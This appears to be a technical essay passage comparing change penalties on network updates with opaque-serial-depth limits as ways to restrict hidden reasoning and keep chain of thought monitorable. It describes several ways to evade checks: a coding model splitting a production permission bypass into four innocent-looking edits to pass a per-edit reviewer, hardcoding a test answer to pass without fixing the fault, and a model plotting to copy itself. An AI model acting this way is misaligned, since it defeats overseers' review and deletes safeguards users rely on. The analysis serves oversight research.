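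Suppose that the data fill the segment from −1 to 1 and every $x$ has to go to $-x$, with each point's path scaled in proportion to its distance from the centre. The smallest value of the Jacobian term is then $\pi^2$ for the half circle and $2\pi(1+h^2)/h$ for the bent routes.

| Route | Kinetic energy of the outermost points | Smallest Jacobian term |
|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 9.87 | 9.87 |
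| Through height 0.5 | 5.00 | 15.7 |
| Through height 0.1 | 4.04 | 63.5 |
| Through height 0.01 | 4.0004 | 628 |

Compared with the half circle, passing at a height of 0.1 lowers the kinetic energy by at most 5.8 units but raises the Jacobian term by about 54. With equal weights on the two penalties, training would favour a much wider turn.

The Jacobian term penalizes the swap only if there are data in the region where the field changes, because Finlay and colleagues measure the Jacobian at the positions of the data points. If the dataset contains only two points, the field can be nearly constant around each of them and change sharply in the empty space between, leaving the term close to zero. Even with dense data, a large enough gain on the task would still outweigh the penalty.

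The more basic problem for oversight is that there is no particular reason to expect a harmful strategy to require a swap. These limits depend on the function's geometry, and two functions with the same geometry can serve completely different purposes.

### Many small steps

A limit on each step also leaves the total distance open. If a network takes $N$ steps of length at most $\varepsilon$, it can travel up to

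$$N\varepsilon .$$

With a cap of 0.1 units per layer, a 60-layer model can change its input by at most 6 units in total, and a looped model that runs those layers ten times can change it by up to 60.

The slope limit is just as easy to get around for functions that don't need points to pass each other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of doubling a number $x$. A single layer would have to add $x$, but that update has a slope of exactly 1, and the limit requires a slope below 1. Two layers can double the number within the limit if each adds about 0.414 times its own input, since $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2} = 2$.

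They also prove a general version for any continuous map that has a continuous inverse and stretches distances by a factor of at most $k$. If the state has twice as many dimensions as the input, $k+4$ layers (rounded down) are enough, which is 14 for a factor of 10. The first layer stores the direction of travel in the extra dimensions, and most of the others then move the point along a straight line in equal steps.

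The same argument applies to a reviewer who approves edits one at a time. Imagine that a coding model makes four changes to a program that deletes customer records:

1. It adds an option to the delete function that turns off the permission check, so that tests can run faster. The check stays on by default.
2. It makes the function read this option from a settings file. If the setting is missing, the check stays on.
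3. It turns the check off in the settings for the test environment.
4. It makes the production settings start from a copy of the test settings, to avoid duplication.

Four edits, each only a few lines long and with an ordinary justification, together let anyone delete records in production. The first three don't change how the production system behaves. The fourth does, but its diff contains no reference to permissions.

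Limiting the size of each edit would not prevent this, and neither would any reasonable limit on the total, because the four edits together might come to ten lines. The reviewer is more likely to catch it by comparing the current program with the last version they examined in full, since the combined diff shows the option, its new source and the copied settings together.

Splitting a change can also help the reviewer. If each of 20 edits had an independent 5 percent chance of looking suspicious, the probability that at least one looked suspicious would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The calculation does not apply when no edit is suspicious on its own, as in this example.

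### The shorter path can be the wrong one

Often several strategies solve the training task, and the penalty favours the one that changes the states least. This may not be the strategy the developer intended.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. One number in its state represents the animal's shape and is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A second number represents the background and is 10 for grass and −10 for sand. The residual blocks can change either number. A classifier then reads one of them, which must be at least 5 for a cow or at most −5 for a camel.

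If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can reach perfect training accuracy using either number. A network that reads the background doesn't have to change anything, because 10 is already more than 5. A network that reads the shape has to raise the shape number from 1 to 5, a squared change of 16. Any positive penalty weight therefore favours the network that reads the background. On new photographs in which 90 percent of the cows stand on sand and 90 percent of the camels on grass, it would be right 10 percent of the time.

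If shape were the larger number, the same penalty would favour the intended feature. The preference disappears if the classifier can multiply the shape number by 5 without penalty, because the blocks then don't have to move anything for either feature. Weight decay on the classifier would bring the preference back, since a large multiplier requires large weights.

A few counterexamples in the training data may not change which feature the penalty favours. Suppose 5 percent of the animals stand on the wrong background. A network that reads the background has to move each of these from −10 to 5, or the reverse, for a squared change of 225. The average over the whole dataset is 11.25, still less than the 16 for the intended feature. The intended feature has the smaller penalty only when more than 7.1 percent of the examples are exceptions.

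To correct the exceptions, the network has to recognize them. It could use the animal's shape or memorize irrelevant details of the training images. The penalty is the same for both, although only the shape would work on new photographs.

Penalizing the size of an edit can favour code that passes a test without fixing the fault. If a function fails a test that expects 42 when the input is 7, a model can rewrite the faulty loop or add a line that returns 42 whenever the input is 7. Both versions pass the test, and the special case may well be the smaller edit.

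### Experiments on regularizers and shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as the background, that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. Nobody appears to have tested whether a change penalty makes a network rely more or less on shortcuts. The least-action experiments of Karkar and colleagues don't answer this, because their test images came from the same source as the training images, so any shortcut would have worked on both.

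The closest evidence concerns other pressures on training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, used a setting much like the example with the animals. Each input had a stable feature of size 1 that always matched the label, a shortcut of size 10 that matched it 90 percent of the time, and 298 numbers of noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time. The classifier was perfect on the training data but less than 40 percent accurate on the test data, although using the stable feature alone would have given 100 percent.

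The reason is that, on data a linear classifier can separate, ordinary training tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. (The margin is the score, counted as positive when the prediction is right.) The shortcut produces a margin of 1 with a weight of 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, whereas the stable feature needs a weight of 1, which is also 1 when squared. The classifier then uses the noise to fit the exceptions, which doesn't help on new data. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few and both the shortcut and the number of noise dimensions are large enough. Adding an explicit penalty on the squared weights didn't remove the problem.

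A penalty on weights differs from a penalty on change, but both favour a feature that is already large. To counter this, Puli and colleagues propose a task loss that rewards the model for giving every example the same margin. If the weights on the stable feature and the shortcut are $w_y$ and $w_z$, then, ignoring noise, the margin is $w_y + 10w_z$ when the shortcut is right and $w_y - 10w_z$ when it is wrong. The two are equal only if $w_z = 0$. Losses of this kind reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without shortcut labels in the training data.

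A general preference for simple functions can have a similar effect. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports an experiment with images that each showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, either of which could predict the label. The researchers scaled the activations of different networks to make the functions they computed before training simpler or more complex. Networks biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate setting and fell as the bias towards complexity grew. If a change penalty also pushes a network towards simple functions, a heavier penalty could make it switch from the digit to the colour.

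A developer who chooses the penalty weight by accuracy on test data that resembles the training set could end up with the setting that relies most on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses linear regression with one intended and one spurious feature. How much the model uses the spurious feature depends on both the strength of the regularization and the correlations in the data. The paper also proves a trade-off between relying on the spurious feature and test loss, so doing so can improve results on data like the training set.

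Methods designed to remove shortcuts aren't fully reliable either. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that these methods sometimes suppress causal features along with spurious ones. A change penalty has even less basis for distinguishing the two, because nothing in it depends on whether a feature is a shortcut.

The coloured-digit task would be a good direct test of change penalties. Researchers could train networks with several penalty weights, then randomize the colour in one test set and the digit in another. To find out whether the penalty follows distance, they would also need to vary how large each feature is when it enters the penalized blocks.

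### Limits on opaque serial depth

A limit on opaque serial depth restricts hidden computation more directly. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) introduced the measure. It describes a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the circuit, so operations that run in parallel don't add to it. A path ends whenever it reaches something people can read, such as a written token.

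Their small worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the activation function. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, so this layer has a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, so the total depth is 9.

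The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, both at the longest text each model accepts. The length of the text accounts for only 340 of the 11,662.

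Later in 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more specific rule for what counts as readable. A model's written reasoning qualifies if the model first learned to produce such output from human-understandable data, if it hasn't gained new symbols without a known meaning, and if nobody has modified it to treat the words as some other kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the words. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

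$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per state and about a million tokens, this is $60 \cdot (52 + 20 + 17) = 5{,}340$.

Sheffield and colleagues' bound for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model is 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. They allow more computation in a single operation, so depths are comparable only within one method. By their method, no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. The depth of such models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If that trend and the growth in training compute continue, depth will double every three to four years.

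Other designs could increase depth much faster. A looped model that runs its whole stack $k$ times between tokens has $k$ times the depth. A model that takes 1,000 hidden reasoning steps in the style of COCONUT has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than those of the company's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could be part of it. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

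### Small updates and hidden depth

Shrinking the updates doesn't change the model's depth, because depth counts operations regardless of their size. Lowering a change penalty sometimes even makes the model deeper.

| Change to the model | Sum of squared updates | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| All states and updates a tenth as large | falls to 1 percent | same |
| Same straight path over twice as many layers | halves | roughly doubles |
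| Same straight path in ten equal loops instead of one | falls to a tenth | ten times as large |
| Ten written reasoning steps instead of ten hidden ones | no fixed effect | falls to about a tenth |

A penalty could reduce the depth of the computation if it made some blocks unnecessary, because a shallower circuit would then compute practically the same function. But a penalty on squared updates favours spreading the change evenly across the layers, and therefore favours keeping all of them in use.

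This matters most in models that can reason for a long time without writing anything. Suppose a looped model takes 10,000 hidden steps, each changing the state by 0.01. The sum of squared updates is $10{,}000 \cdot 0.0001 = 1$, the same as for one step of length 1. A kinetic energy penalty would be higher for the long route because it also counts the number of steps, but it would only discourage that route. A depth limit would exclude the 10,000 steps, however small they were.

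The argument for limiting depth is that some dangerous plans probably take many steps in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that plots to start an unauthorized copy of itself. If the necessary reasoning is longer than the model can fit between written tokens, part of it has to appear in the text, where a monitor could see it. Complexity theory supports the general idea, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems under widely believed conjectures. Those results concern how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular plan needs more than 5,340 operations.

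A depth limit also has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate the depth from the design before training, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it. The effect of a change penalty is known only after training and depends on the penalty weight, the scale of the states and which parts of the network the penalty covers.

Depth is still an imperfect measure of hidden reasoning. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets about 12,200 of its depth from a normalization procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, since the procedure can't do dangerous reasoning. They also count written reasoning as readable even when training has made it garbled. The measured depth can depend heavily on what one accepts as readable, as the two very different figures for DiffusionGemma showed.

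A limit on depth doesn't rule out harmful strategies that need very little sequential computation, such as classifying an animal by its background or returning a memorized answer to a known test. It also allows any amount of parallel work. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the total computation that a system of models does without going through text as well, to cover large groups of agents that exchange hidden states.

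A depth limit restricts long hidden reasoning more strongly than a change penalty does, because training can't exceed the limit in exchange for better performance. A change penalty could still influence which computation the model uses within that limit. A developer who wants both should fix the number of layers and loops before adding the penalty. Otherwise, the easiest way to make the updates smaller may be to add hidden steps.
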